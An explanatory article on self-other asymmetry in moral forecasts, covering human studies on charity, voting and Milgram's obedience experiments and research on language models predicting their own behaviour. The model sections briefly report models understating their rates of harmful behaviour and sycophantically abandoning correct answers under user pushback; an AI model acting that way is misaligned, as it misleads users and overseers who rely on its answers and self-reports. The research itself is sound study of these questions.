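# Self-other asymmetry in moral predictions by humans and language models

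## Forecasts about oneself, forecasts about others, and behaviour

Self-other asymmetry in moral prediction is the difference between how people expect themselves to act when there is a right thing to do and how they expect others to act. Social psychologists study it by asking people to predict whether they and their peers would do something, such as give to charity, vote or refuse an unjust order, and then measuring how often people do it. Most people predict better behaviour for themselves than for their peers, which psychologists call the holier-than-thou effect. Researchers have since begun to put the same pair of questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly because nobody can test a model in every setting where people will use it, so it would be convenient if they could ask the model how it would behave.

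This work uses three rates, each between 0 and 100%. The self-forecast, S, is the likelihood a person or model gives for acting in a certain way themselves. The other-forecast, O, is the likelihood they give for someone else acting that way. Measured behaviour, B, is how often people or models act that way when they face the situation. A student who puts her chance of giving at 70% has an S of 70%. A group's S is the average over its members, or the share who answer yes if the question allows only yes or no.

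Researchers measure B in one of two ways, both of which Dunning (2013) describes in *The paradox of knowing*, a review of his laboratory's work on self-insight. They can check later what the forecasters did, or they can put a comparable group into the situation. Following the forecasters lets researchers match each forecast with an act, but people who have just forecast that they will be generous may feel bound to live up to it. Using a separate group avoids that problem but gives only a group rate.

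### One gap, two errors

The self-other gap is S − O. Adding and subtracting B splits it in two:

S − O = (S − B) − (O − B)

S − B is the error people make about themselves, and O − B is the error they make about others. Forecasters flatter themselves when S is above O for a good act, or below O for a harmful one such as lying.

Different mistakes can produce the same gap. In the invented table below, four groups give identical answers to a questionnaire about a charity collection, with S at 80% and O at 60%.

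| What the group gets wrong | S | O | B | S − B | O − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates itself | 80 | 60 | 60 | +20 | 0 |
| Underrates its peers | 80 | 60 | 80 | 0 | −20 |
| Does some of each | 80 | 60 | 70 | +10 | −10 |
| Overrates everyone, itself most | 80 | 60 | 45 | +35 | +15 |

Further questioning could not separate these groups, because they differ only in what their members do. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people are cynical about their peers and right about themselves, or charitable to themselves and right about their peers. Their four studies of generous and selfless acts suggested that people are too charitable to themselves. This may not hold for other kinds of conduct, and some fields have never collected the data needed to find out. For example, people claim to eat more healthily than their peers, but according to *I Eat Healthier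 Than You*, no known study had assessed people's views of themselves and of their peers separately, so nobody could tell whether they were wrong about themselves, their peers or both.

Psychologists call it overestimation when people think their own performance is better than it is (S above B), and overplacement when people rank themselves too high relative to others. Moore and Healy (2008) objected that researchers had often treated the two as interchangeable. The distinction matters for the group that underrates its peers. Its members are exactly right about themselves, so they don't overestimate their own performance, but they still place themselves 20 points above people who behave just as they do.

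### When a whole group must be wrong

Suppose each of a hundred students forecasts her own chance of giving (S) and the average rate among the other ninety-nine (O). If all the forecasts were sound, the average S and the average O would both equal the group's actual rate (B), apart from chance variation, so the average gap between them would be about zero. If instead every student's S exceeds her O, the average S exceeds the average O, and they cannot both equal B. Any particular student may still be right, since some people are more generous than the rest. But the group's forecasts are wrong on average, and the comparison alone cannot show whether the error lies in S or in O.

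This argument is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that some people must be fooling themselves because most rank themselves above average. Readers tend to draw that conclusion from the many surveys reporting this pattern, but *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) showed that it does not follow. In its example, which *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2009) sets out in full, a third of drivers have low skill, a third medium and a third high, and their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and 0% respectively. At first, no driver knows their own skill. After one period of driving, 60% have caused no accident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives each of these drivers a 5/9 chance of high skill, a 1/3 chance of medium skill and a 1/9 chance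 of low skill. So 60% of drivers have good reason to rank themselves above average, and nobody has reasoned badly.

Despite this objection, a gap in average rates is still evidence of error, although a majority that ranks itself above average is not. A driver with a clean record should put his own chance of an accident next time at 2/9, about 22%, and a driver who has caused one should put it at 2/3. The first group is 60% of drivers and the second is 40%, so the average forecast is 40%, which is the true rate for the population. Most drivers forecast fewer accidents for themselves than for drivers at large and a minority forecast many more, but the average gap is zero.

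Rankings can reveal error too, but only with more information. Suppose a fraction y of a group believes that it has at least a probability q of being in the top x. Benoît and Dubra proved that rational people can hold these beliefs if and only if q × y is no greater than x. For example, if seven of ten people about to sit a maths test each see at least an even chance of finishing in the top three, then q × y is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which exceeds 0.3, so their beliefs can't all be rational. If six do, the product is exactly 0.3, and their beliefs would be reasonable if, say, those six hold advanced degrees in mathematics and know nothing about how they compare with one another. Most surveys don't measure q. In a well-known survey from 1981, 82.5% of American subjects put themselves in the top 30% of drivers. Whether that is irrational depends on whether they meant that they were more likely than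 not to be in the top 30% or were giving their average guess.

Results from tests that meet this standard have changed over time. In the 2009 working paper, Benoît and colleagues had people choose between betting on their own score in an easy quiz and taking a lottery with known odds. The choices of 129 subjects were consistent with rational self-assessment. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) then reported two experiments, again with easy quizzes, in which people overplaced themselves by more than a rational population interested only in money could. So the objection disqualified much of the older evidence, but overplacement has still appeared in tests that meet the standard.

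All of this assumes that the people who answer belong to the group they are answering about. Students who compare themselves with other students at their university meet this condition, but food bank volunteers who compare themselves with the general public do not, and the volunteers may be right to expect more of themselves.

### Level and order

A forecast can be good in two unrelated ways. Level error is the forecast minus the measured rate, so it shows whether forecasts are too high or too low. Ordering accuracy is how well forecasts rank people or situations by what happens. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, r, which is 1 when forecasts and measured rates have a perfect increasing linear relationship, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when they have a perfect decreasing one.

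Here are five invented situations and two invented forecasters, Ana and Tom. Each figure is the percentage of people who do the decent thing.

| Situation | Measured | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a stranger pick up dropped papers | 80 | 50 | 95 |
| Return excess change to a cashier | 60 | 40 | 85 |
| Admit a mistake a colleague is taking the blame for | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Give to a street collection | 40 | 70 | 75 |
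| Object to an unfair order | 20 | 60 | 65 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** | **80** |
| **Level error** | | **0** | **+30** |
| **Ordering accuracy (r)** | | **−0.42** | **1.00** |

Ana's forecasts of how well people will behave are exactly right on average, but she is badly wrong about which situations they will behave best in. Tom ranks the situations perfectly but greatly overestimates people's behaviour in all of them. Their typical errors are similar, at 28 points for Ana and 30 for Tom, though Tom's are much easier to correct. Subtracting 30 points from each of his forecasts reduces his typical error to 8, while no such adjustment fixes Ana's. Neither is a reliable guide to how often people will object to an unfair order, but Tom's ranking shows in which situations they are least likely to.

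The correlation r is also undefined when a forecaster gives the same figure for everything. This happens when a language model forecasts a 0% rate of some bad behaviour for itself in every situation, as models sometimes do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which tests models' self-forecasts across nine evaluations, counts the correlation as zero in such cases. It reports level error separately, as the average of forecast minus measured rate, so a negative number for a harmful behaviour means a model has understated it.

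Studies of humans and studies of models usually compute ordering accuracy over different things. Human studies rank people, for example by testing whether those who gave themselves a higher chance of voting voted more than those who gave themselves a lower one. In one such study that Dunning describes, self-forecasts correlated with voting at r = .51, and forecasts by peers who had only five pieces of information about the person correlated at .48. Vazire and Mehl took a similar approach to everyday behaviour in *Knowing me, knowing you* (2008). They unobtrusively recorded how often people did various things over four days, and found that close acquaintances predicted these frequencies as accurately as the people themselves.

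The model studies rank situations separately for each model. Blandfort and Pawar correlate a model's forecasts with its measured rates across many situations, then average the result over models and evaluations. This tests whether a model's forecasts identify the situations in which it will misbehave. A human r of .5 and a model r of .5 therefore measure different skills and should not be treated as equivalent.

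The difference also affects whether a generic forecast about others can be used for ranking. A forecast about "students in general" is one number, the same for every student, so it cannot be used to rank them. Human studies of ranking therefore need a peer who knows something about the particular person. A forecast about what assistants in general would do varies by situation, and it can be used to rank situations very well even though it contains no information about the particular model.

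### What it means for a model to have a rate

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts these numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on sample conversations with good answers, then on comparisons in which people or other models mark one answer as better than another (preference tuning), and often on tasks that a program can check. Post-training gives the model most of its manner, such as answering as "I", trying to be helpful, and declining some requests. Blandfort and Pawar observe that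 neither pretraining nor preference tuning rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it draws one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If researchers put a model into a situation a hundred times and it lies in thirty of them, its rate of lying in that situation is 30%. Sometimes they also pool related questions. For example, Blandfort and Pawar measure sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user, as how often a model abandons a correct answer on a given exam subject once the user pushes back.

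In a typical human experiment, each participant acts once, so a rate of giving can be measured only for the group. A single model can be run repeatedly to estimate its own rate, but the precision depends on the number of runs. If the true rate is 30%, ten runs will often give 20% or 40%, and even a perfect forecaster would then look imperfect. Blandfort and Pawar account for this by estimating, for each model and evaluation, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach given the noise. They exclude cases where a model's behaviour is too noisy or too constant to rank the situations meaningfully.

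### Who counts as the "other" for a model

When a psychologist asks students about "others", the word normally means other students. When a model is asked, it could mean at least three different groups, and predictions about each can be checked against that group's measured behaviour.

One candidate for the "other" is people in general. Experiments on humans supply the true rates, and pretraining text contains many descriptions of how people behave, but a model is not a person, so the comparison is between two kinds of agent. Another candidate is AI assistants in general. Researchers ask, for instance, what "capable AI agents in general" would do. A model does belong to that group, but nobody has a list of its members, so researchers use the average over the models they have tested. The last candidate is a specific named model. Researchers can measure its rate directly, but the model making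 the forecast may know little about it, particularly if the named model came out after the forecasting model's training data ends.

With any of these, the self and the other may really differ, and the decomposition needs a third term. Write B-self for the model's own measured rate and B-other for that of the comparison group:

S − O = (S − B-self) − (O − B-other) + (B-self − B-other)

Within one group of students the last term averages out to zero, which is why it could be left out above. For a model and people it may be most of the gap. Suppose a model forecasts that it would return a lost wallet 98% of the time and that people would do so 60% of the time, and suppose the measured rates are 97% and 62%. The gap between the forecasts is 38 points. The model is 1 point too high about itself and 2 points too low about people, and the other 35 points are a real difference in behaviour, so it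 would be wrong to call the gap a bias. Such differences are expected, since developers use post-training to make models more helpful and scrupulous than the average author of web text, and a model that returns a wallet in a simulated scene gives up no money of its own. A large gap between a model's forecasts for itself and for people is therefore not evidence of vanity until someone has measured how both behave.

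The argument about groups partly applies again when a model is compared with AI assistants in general. One model may well behave better than the average assistant, but if every model in a pool forecasts better behaviour for itself than for the pool, some of those forecasts are wrong.

The other-forecast can also be used to predict one's own behaviour. Dunning advises people who need an accurate forecast of their own conduct to ask what others would do in the same situation and adopt the answer. Similarly, a model can be asked the generic-agent question and its answer treated as a forecast of that model's own behaviour. The error is then O − B-self, which can be large for a model with unusual habits even if the answer describes other assistants perfectly.

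## Generosity and cooperation: what people predict and what they do

Epley and Dunning's 2000 paper reports six studies of Cornell University students. In four of them, students predicted their own behaviour and that of their peers, and the researchers compared both predictions with what students did. The situations were buying a flower for charity, cooperating in a game, giving away part of a fee, and taking on an unpleasant task so that someone else wouldn't have to.

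### Daffodils

Daffodil Days was a four-day campus event that raised money for the American Cancer Society. About five weeks beforehand, 251 students made their forecasts, according to Carey (2009) in the *New York Times*. Of these students, 83% said they would buy at least one flower, and on average they expected 56% of their peers to buy one. *Science Behind Holier Than Thou* (Sanidopoulos, 2010), a repost of an ABC News article, explains that the researchers later returned to the same classroom and asked who had bought a daffodil, and 43% had.

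The students' forecasts were therefore 40 points too high for themselves and 13 points too high for their peers, which accounts for the 27-point gap. They expected 30% more buyers among their peers than there were, so Carey's statement that forecasts about peers in this line of research tend to be "dead-on accurate" is too generous for this study.

Because the same students made the predictions and later reported what they did, the figures also show that at least 40 in every 100 predicted they would buy a flower and didn't, which is about half of those who predicted a purchase. The number is 40 if none of the 17% who said they would not buy a flower bought one, and higher if any did.

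### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate with or betray the other, without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both betray, and that if only one betrays, the betrayer gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Each player then earns more by betraying, whatever the other does: $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other betrays. But if both betray, they get $1 each when they could have had $3. Any amounts in the same order create the same problem.

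Dunning reports that 84% of participants said they would cooperate, while they expected 64% of others to do so. The actual rate was 61%. Participants therefore overestimated their own cooperation by 23 points and that of others by 3, which accounts for the 20-point gap between the two predictions.

Players who expect most people to cooperate still earn more by betraying. With the invented payoffs, a player whose partner has a 64% chance of cooperating earns $1.92 on average by cooperating and $3.56 by betraying. So participants who said they would cooperate were predicting that they would give up money, like the students who planned to buy daffodils.

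### Giving away a fee, and sparing a child

Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) describes another study, in which the researchers paid students $5 for taking part and gave them a chance to donate some of it. Students said they would donate roughly half, and that other students would donate about $1.80 on average. The average donation was $1.53.

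According to the news release, the charities received $19.89 in total and would have received $31.72 if the students had followed through on their intentions. Dividing $19.89 by the average donation of $1.53 gives 13 donors, so the average self-forecast was $2.44. The students overestimated their own donations by 91 cents on average and those of others by 27 cents, which accounts for the 64-cent gap between the two forecasts.

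The group had only thirteen people, so if one student who gave nothing had given the full $5, the average would have risen by 38 cents, more than the whole error in predictions about others. The study is therefore weak evidence that students predict their peers accurately. It is better evidence that they overrated themselves, though still not strong by itself.

In the last situation, students could do an onerous, time-consuming task themselves or leave it to someone else and do an easier one. For some, the other person was another college student, and for others it was a 10-year-old girl who would presumably struggle with the task. Many students predicted that they would take the hard task, particularly to spare the girl. When students actually had to choose, most took the easy task, and they were just as likely to do so when the hard one went to the girl.

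In the paper's two remaining studies, participants were fairly willing to use base rates (how often people in general do something) to predict what others would do, but unwilling to use them to predict their own behaviour.

### Voting

The voting result often comes up alongside these experiments, but it seems to come from a separate paper that Epley and Dunning published in 2006. Dunning's 2013 review cites "Study 2" of the 2000 paper for both voting and the Prisoner's Dilemma, which seems right for the game but wrong for voting. Critcher and Dunning's *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness* (2013) cites the 2000 paper for the Prisoner's Dilemma and charity. *On the psychology of self-prediction* cites it for charity and credits voting to the 2006 paper. The abstract of the 2000 paper mentions only generous, kind and selfless acts.

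In the voting study, 90% of the eligible students in a large psychology class said they would vote in an upcoming US presidential election. Each then gave another student some information about themselves, such as how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. The students who received this information predicted that 67% of their peers would vote, and 61% did. The self-forecasts were therefore 29 points too high and the peers' forecasts 6 points too high, a difference of 23 points.

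In the daffodil study, the same students forecast their own behavior and their peers', so the 56% was their opinion of their peers in general. In the voting study, the 67% came from someone else, who judged one particular voter on a few facts. The voting result therefore shows that an outsider's forecast was closer to the truth on average, but it doesn't show what the voters thought of other students.

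John Sanidopoulos' repost gives a second set of averages, perhaps from a different election, with 84% for the self-forecast, 67% for peers and 68% for turnout. The table shows both sets alongside the other studies, with donations as a percentage of the $5 fee.

| Situation | S | O | B | S − O | S − B | O − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83 | 56 | 43 | 27 | +40 | +13 |
| Cooperating in the game | 84 | 64 | 61 | 20 | +23 | +3 |
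| Donating from the fee | 49 | 36 | 31 | 13 | +18 | +5 |
| Voting (Dunning's figures) | 90 | 67 | 61 | 23 | +29 | +6 |
| Voting (ABC News figures) | 84 | 67 | 68 | 17 | +16 | −1 |

In the first four rows, the self-other gap is smaller than people's error about themselves, because they were also somewhat too optimistic about others. For daffodils, the gap understates the self-error by 13 points.

Group averages can also hide errors that cancel out. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* pooled seven pre-election surveys covering 29,403 people and three elections, and checked afterwards who had voted. Many people who had said they would vote did not, and many who had said they would not vote did. In the psychology class, only 10% predicted they would not vote, so at most 10 of every 100 students could have voted after predicting they wouldn't. Between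 29 and 39 of every 100 must have predicted they would vote but did not.

### Does asking people change what they do?

In the daffodil study, the researchers went back to the students who had made the forecasts, so some of them may have felt bound by what they had said. Evidence for this effect comes from three experiments by the psychologist Steven Sherman, in which people mispredicted what they would do but then tended to act as they had predicted, which partly erased the error. Later researchers telephoned students in Ohio a day or two before an election and asked them to predict whether they would vote, and this raised turnout.

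If the same thing happened at Cornell, more of the 251 students bought daffodils than would have if nobody had asked them. The 43% figure may also be too high because the students reported their own purchases, and some may have claimed one they never made. Both problems would make B too high, so correcting them would increase the error about peers as well as the error about oneself. The finding that people overrate themselves would still hold, but their forecasts about others may be slightly less accurate than they appear.

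Yes-or-no forecasts can also make people look overoptimistic when they have judged their chances correctly. A student who gives herself a 55% chance of buying a flower will answer yes. If every student is like her, all of them will predict a purchase and about 55% will make one, though nobody has misjudged their chances. Taken alone, the daffodil figures could arise this way. If the 83% who said yes each had a chance of just over one half, about 42% of the class would buy a flower, and 43% did. The same effect could explain the figures on cooperation and voting.

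This seems unlikely to be the main explanation. It would mean that almost every student who said yes in the daffodil study was unsure, and that students privately thought themselves less likely to buy a flower than their peers, for whom they predicted 56%. It also can't explain the donation study, in which students forecast an amount of money rather than a yes or no. The donation study is therefore more important than its thirteen donors would suggest, and a larger version would be more useful than another study of yes-or-no forecasts.

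### How the question about others affects the answer

Researchers can elicit an other-forecast by asking what percentage of students will do something or how likely one randomly chosen student is to do it. Critcher and Dunning found that these questions get different answers, although they should get the same one. They told 91 Yale undergraduates about a supposed survey of more than 41,000 students and gave them a precise definition of academic honesty over the previous 30 days. Those who estimated the percentage of honest students put it at 48% on average, while those who estimated the chance that one random student, known only by the initials LB, had been honest put it at 62%. The difference was 0.72 standard deviations, which is large for a small change in wording.

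Six further studies tested five explanations, and the results supported one: people consider conscience when thinking about what an individual would do, but social norms and pressures when thinking about a population. More recent research points to a different cause. According to PsyPost's *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals*, participants expected being cynical about a specific person to feel more unpleasant than being cynical about a group.

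Whichever explanation is right, the 14-point difference is larger than the error in predictions about others in any row of the table. If Epley and Dunning had asked how likely one random student was to buy a daffodil, the answer might have been nearer 70% than 56%. That would have halved the self-other gap and made predictions about peers look much less accurate. The conclusion that people judge others well therefore applies mainly to questions about what percentage of a group will do something.

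### Replications, and people other than Cornell students

Later studies have found the same over-optimism in new situations. *On the psychology of self-prediction* cites two papers from other research teams showing that people overestimate how likely they are to donate blood. Emily Balcetis and Dunning ran three more studies, and The Psychologist reported that participants predicted other people's altruism more reliably than their own. One of the three again involved donating part of a participation fee. Another involved helping someone who had spilled a box of puzzle pieces, and it bears on why people mispredict their own behavior. These studies extend the original finding, but they don't repeat the original procedures with larger samples, which the original donation study in particular needs.

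In a much larger literature, researchers ask people to rate their own character but don't observe what they do. In a study by Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay, 270 adults rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that nearly all of them rated themselves highly on moral traits such as honesty and trustworthiness and rated the average person distinctly lower. Even people with relatively low self-esteem did this. According to Scientific American's *Most People Consider Themselves to Be Morally Superior*, people's tendency to rate themselves above others, called the self-enhancement effect, is strongest for moral characteristics.

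Tappin and McKay compared people's ratings of the average person with the average of everyone's self-ratings. They treated the average self-rating as the true average and concluded that nearly all participants had irrationally inflated their moral qualities. But the gap doesn't show which ratings are wrong, and people may be underestimating others instead. KUNC's *Do You Suffer From Illusions of Moral Superiority* (2017) explains that underestimating others could be useful, since wrongly trusting a dishonest person can do more harm than wrongly distrusting an honest one.

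Ratings of moral superiority are also poor predictors of how an individual will act. In two studies, researchers compared these ratings with choices in the Dictator Game, in which one player divides money with someone who has no say, and the Trust Game, in which one player sends money that increases before it reaches the other, who decides how much to return. People who considered themselves more morally superior were no more or less fair or trustworthy in these games.

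Epley has since narrowed the claim. After a series of experiments, described in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, he and Nadav Klein concluded that people see themselves as less evil than others, but not holier. If so, the self-other gap should be wider for acts people would be ashamed of, such as leaving a child to do the hard job, than for exceptional generosity.

Most of this evidence comes from American students, and one of the few tests outside that group found an exception. Children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give to other children and how many other children would give on average. A week later, the researchers asked them to donate. Dunning reports that children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave, on average, as many as they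 had predicted. Both groups accurately predicted what their peers would give.

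## Obeying authority: both forecasts fail

In Epley and Dunning's studies of charity, cooperation and voting, forecasts about others were off by at most 13 points. People are far worse at forecasting whether others will obey a harmful order, and worse still at forecasting their own response. The best-known evidence comes from psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, run mostly at Yale University in 1961 and 1962.

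### Milgram's procedure and the forecasts

In the version that Milgram (1963) described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, 40 men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale for what they thought was a study of memory and learning. Each drew lots with an accountant who worked for Milgram and posed as another volunteer. Milgram had rigged the draw so that the volunteer always became the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then tested him on pairs of words and had to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time.

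The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. After 315 volts the teacher heard nothing more from the learner. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the teacher still refused.

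Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen men stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26, or 65%, went to 450. The average highest shock was 405 volts.

Milgram asked 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, to read a detailed description of the experiment and predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. Their estimates of how many would reach 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3 and averaged 1.2, so their forecast for others was 64 percentage points too low. Professional training didn't help. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) notes that the rate in a very similar version, 62.5%, was 500 times what psychiatrists had estimated from the protocol, which puts their estimate at about one person in 800.

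These forecasts are all about others, but Milgram also collected self-forecasts. *Shock Treatment*, a paper about a digital restaging of the experiment, compares them with behaviour. On average, people estimated that they would stop at 146 volts, but the average highest shock in the corresponding versions of the experiment was 345, about 13 switches higher. In the restaging, all 14 participants went to at least 195 volts and the average highest shock was 301, much closer to the average for Milgram's teachers than to the self-forecasts.

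The forecasters may have imagined a different situation from the one the teachers thought they were in. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) links the failed forecasts to a dispute about what the teachers' behaviour meant. Milgram saw it as destructive obedience, but a more benign interpretation is that the teachers trusted the experimenter. If so, they may have believed his assurance that the shocks caused no permanent damage, while people reading a description imagined torturing someone. This might explain why the forecasts were wrong, but they still failed, because the forecasters had to predict what people would do, whatever their reasons.

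### How much the rate depends on the situation

The 65% figure comes from one of 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying, and found that 323 of the 740 participants (43.6%) went that far. The rates varied widely between versions, as this selection shows.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5 |
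| Learner in the next room does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65 |
| Learner in the next room cries out | 25 of 40 | 62.5 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30 |
| Experimenter leaves the teacher to continue alone | 9 of 40 | 22.5 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10 |
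| Teacher chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 | 2.5 |

The Yale seniors' forecast of 1.2% is close to the result of the last version, in which nobody told the teacher to increase the voltage. The seniors therefore seem to have given almost no weight to the experimenter's orders.

The 43.6% is therefore an average over the situations that Milgram happened to test, not a general human rate of obedience. The rate for each version is also imprecise, because most versions had only 40 participants. Two versions that differed only in which actors played the learner and the experimenter had rates of 65% and 50%.

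A statistical analysis by Haslam and colleagues suggested that eight of the 14 features they coded affected obedience, including how close the learner was, whether the experimenter gave explicit orders and whether other teachers refused. The prestige of the setting had no detectable effect. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) found that obedience in a modified procedure stayed close to Milgram's levels regardless of where they ran it or how they justified it.

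Critics have also questioned what the 65% measures. Milgram wrote that, with few exceptions, his participants believed the shocks were real, but Haslam and colleagues point out that many seemed sceptical and that, in recordings, the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts. The Psychologist reports that about 66% of participants who truly believed in the situation disobeyed, so about 34% obeyed. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of the recordings which found that apparently obedient participants broke the study's rules most of the time, so "obedience" may not describe their behaviour well. But even if the right figure is 34%, the seniors' forecast was 33 points too low.

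Later experiments don't suggest that Milgram's participants were unusual. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) tested 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, when they first heard the learner protest. Because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past this point had continued to the end, Burger could estimate what the new participants would have done. He found obedience only slightly lower than Milgram had. The Psychologist reports that in a partial replication in Poland, 90% of participants went to the highest shock level used.

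### People who already know about the experiment

Someone who has heard of Milgram's results should be able to make better forecasts, about themselves as well as others. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) tested this in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, with 564 people from an online panel in Poland, excluding students and graduates of psychology, sociology and pedagogy. Participants watched a six-minute presentation of Milgram's procedure, without the results, and answered questions to check that they had paid attention. On a scale of 30 switches, they then marked the last one they thought the average person in studies around the world had pressed, and the last one they would press themselves. Finally, they said whether they had already known about Milgram's experiments, and 89 had.

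The self-other gap was larger among these 89 people, although Grzyb and Dolinski had expected it to be smaller or absent. The table gives the participants' answers in volts and uses the 405-volt average from Milgram's 1963 paper for B.

| Group | S | O | S − O | S − B | O − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of the experiments (475 people) | 94 | 161 | −67 | −311 | −244 |
| Had heard of them (89 people) | 111 | 203 | −92 | −294 | −202 |

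Obeying is the harmful act here, so a negative gap means that people expect to behave better than others. Compared with people who did not know about the experiments, those who did gave forecasts that were 42 volts higher for the average person but only 17 volts higher for themselves, and the 17-volt difference was not statistically significant. The gap was larger among those who knew because their forecasts were more accurate for others but little different for themselves.

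The paper's overall averages, 102 volts for oneself and 182 for the average person, give the two groups equal weight although one is five times as large as the other. Weighted by size, the averages are about 97 and 167.

The evidence that the gap grew is weaker than it looks. The test statistics in the paper imply that the 26-volt increase has a standard error of about 13, so it falls just short of statistical significance. The 17-volt rise in self-forecasts has a standard error of about 11, so the true rise could be zero, or nearly as large as the rise in forecasts about others. People who had heard of Milgram may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as education. Those who had read about the experiment or seen a film of it may not have remembered the result. Even these 89 people expected the average person to stop at about half the voltage that Milgram's participants reached.

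Participants also forecast when average people from five countries would stop. Their forecasts averaged 134 volts for the English and the French, 170 for Poles, 190 for Germans and 241 for Russians. They thought they would stop before the average person from any of these countries. But their forecasts for the English and the Russians differed by 107 volts, more than their forecasts for themselves and the average person did, so who the "others" are can affect a forecast more than whether it is about oneself. The order of the countries largely follows how favourably Poles viewed each nation at the time.

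*Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco, Reitler and several co-authors, 2025) is a later American study that addressed the problem that people who know about Milgram may differ from those who don't. Neuroscience News described it in June 2025 in *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure*. The researchers had 414 adults read a gripping first-person account of the experiment, and told half of them, before they made any forecasts, that 65% of the original participants had obeyed completely. Everyone then made their forecasts on a dial from 1, for quitting after the first shock, to 31, for complete obedience.

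On average, people thought they would quit at about 7 (roughly 105 volts) and that the average person would quit at about 12 (roughly 180 volts), close to the Polish figures. Neuroscience News reports that people who had been told the 65% figure gave significantly higher forecasts for the average person but not for themselves. The researchers controlled who was told the figure, so this result is better evidence than the Polish survey that people apply it to others but not to themselves.

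The informed half almost certainly didn't fully apply the figure they had just read to others either. If 65% of people go to 31, the average must be at least 20.5, even if everyone else quits after the first shock. But forecasts for the average person averaged about 12 across both halves. If the informed half had averaged 20.5, the uninformed half would have averaged about 3.5, which is unlikely because people typically predicted much higher levels for themselves.

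ScienceBlog's *Most People Think They’d Resist Authority* adds that highly conscientious people predicted that they would obey less, although conscientious people had obeyed more in earlier replications. If that is right, self-forecasts may be wrong about which people obey more as well as about how much people obey, at least for this trait.

A person who learns that 65% of Milgram's participants obeyed may still reasonably expect to stop early, since 35% did stop. The same expectation is hard to defend for a whole group, unless the group differs from Milgram's participants. Perhaps it does, and learning about the experiment might itself make people more defiant. If so, their self-forecasts would be less wrong than they appear. Neither survey put its respondents in the situation, so this possibility can't be ruled out from their results.

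### An unethical request in Amsterdam

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, came closer to a direct comparison by recruiting both forecasters and participants from VU University Amsterdam. Participants could obey the authority, refuse, or report the authority.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of the 149 participants to name a few fellow students. He then described an experiment on sensory deprivation in Rome, in which six people had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had refused. He wanted to repeat the experiment in Amsterdam, although some scientists thought young brains might be more sensitive. He asked the participant to write a statement persuading the named students to take part. It had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list such as "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the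 negative effects. He left the participant alone for three minutes to think, then for seven minutes in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university research committee. Participants who thought the research was unethical could report it anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox.

Of the 149 participants, 114 wrote the statement and did not report him, 21 refused, and 14 reported him to the committee. Nine of these 14 had also written the statement. The researchers described the situation in detail to a separate group of 138 students and asked what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

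| Reaction | S | O | B | S − O | S − B | O − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6 | 18.8 | 76.5 | −15.2 | −72.9 | −57.7 |
| Refuse | 31.9 | 43.9 | 14.1 | −12.0 | +17.8 | +29.8 |
| Blow the whistle | 64.5 | 37.3 | 9.4 | +27.2 | +55.1 | +27.9 |

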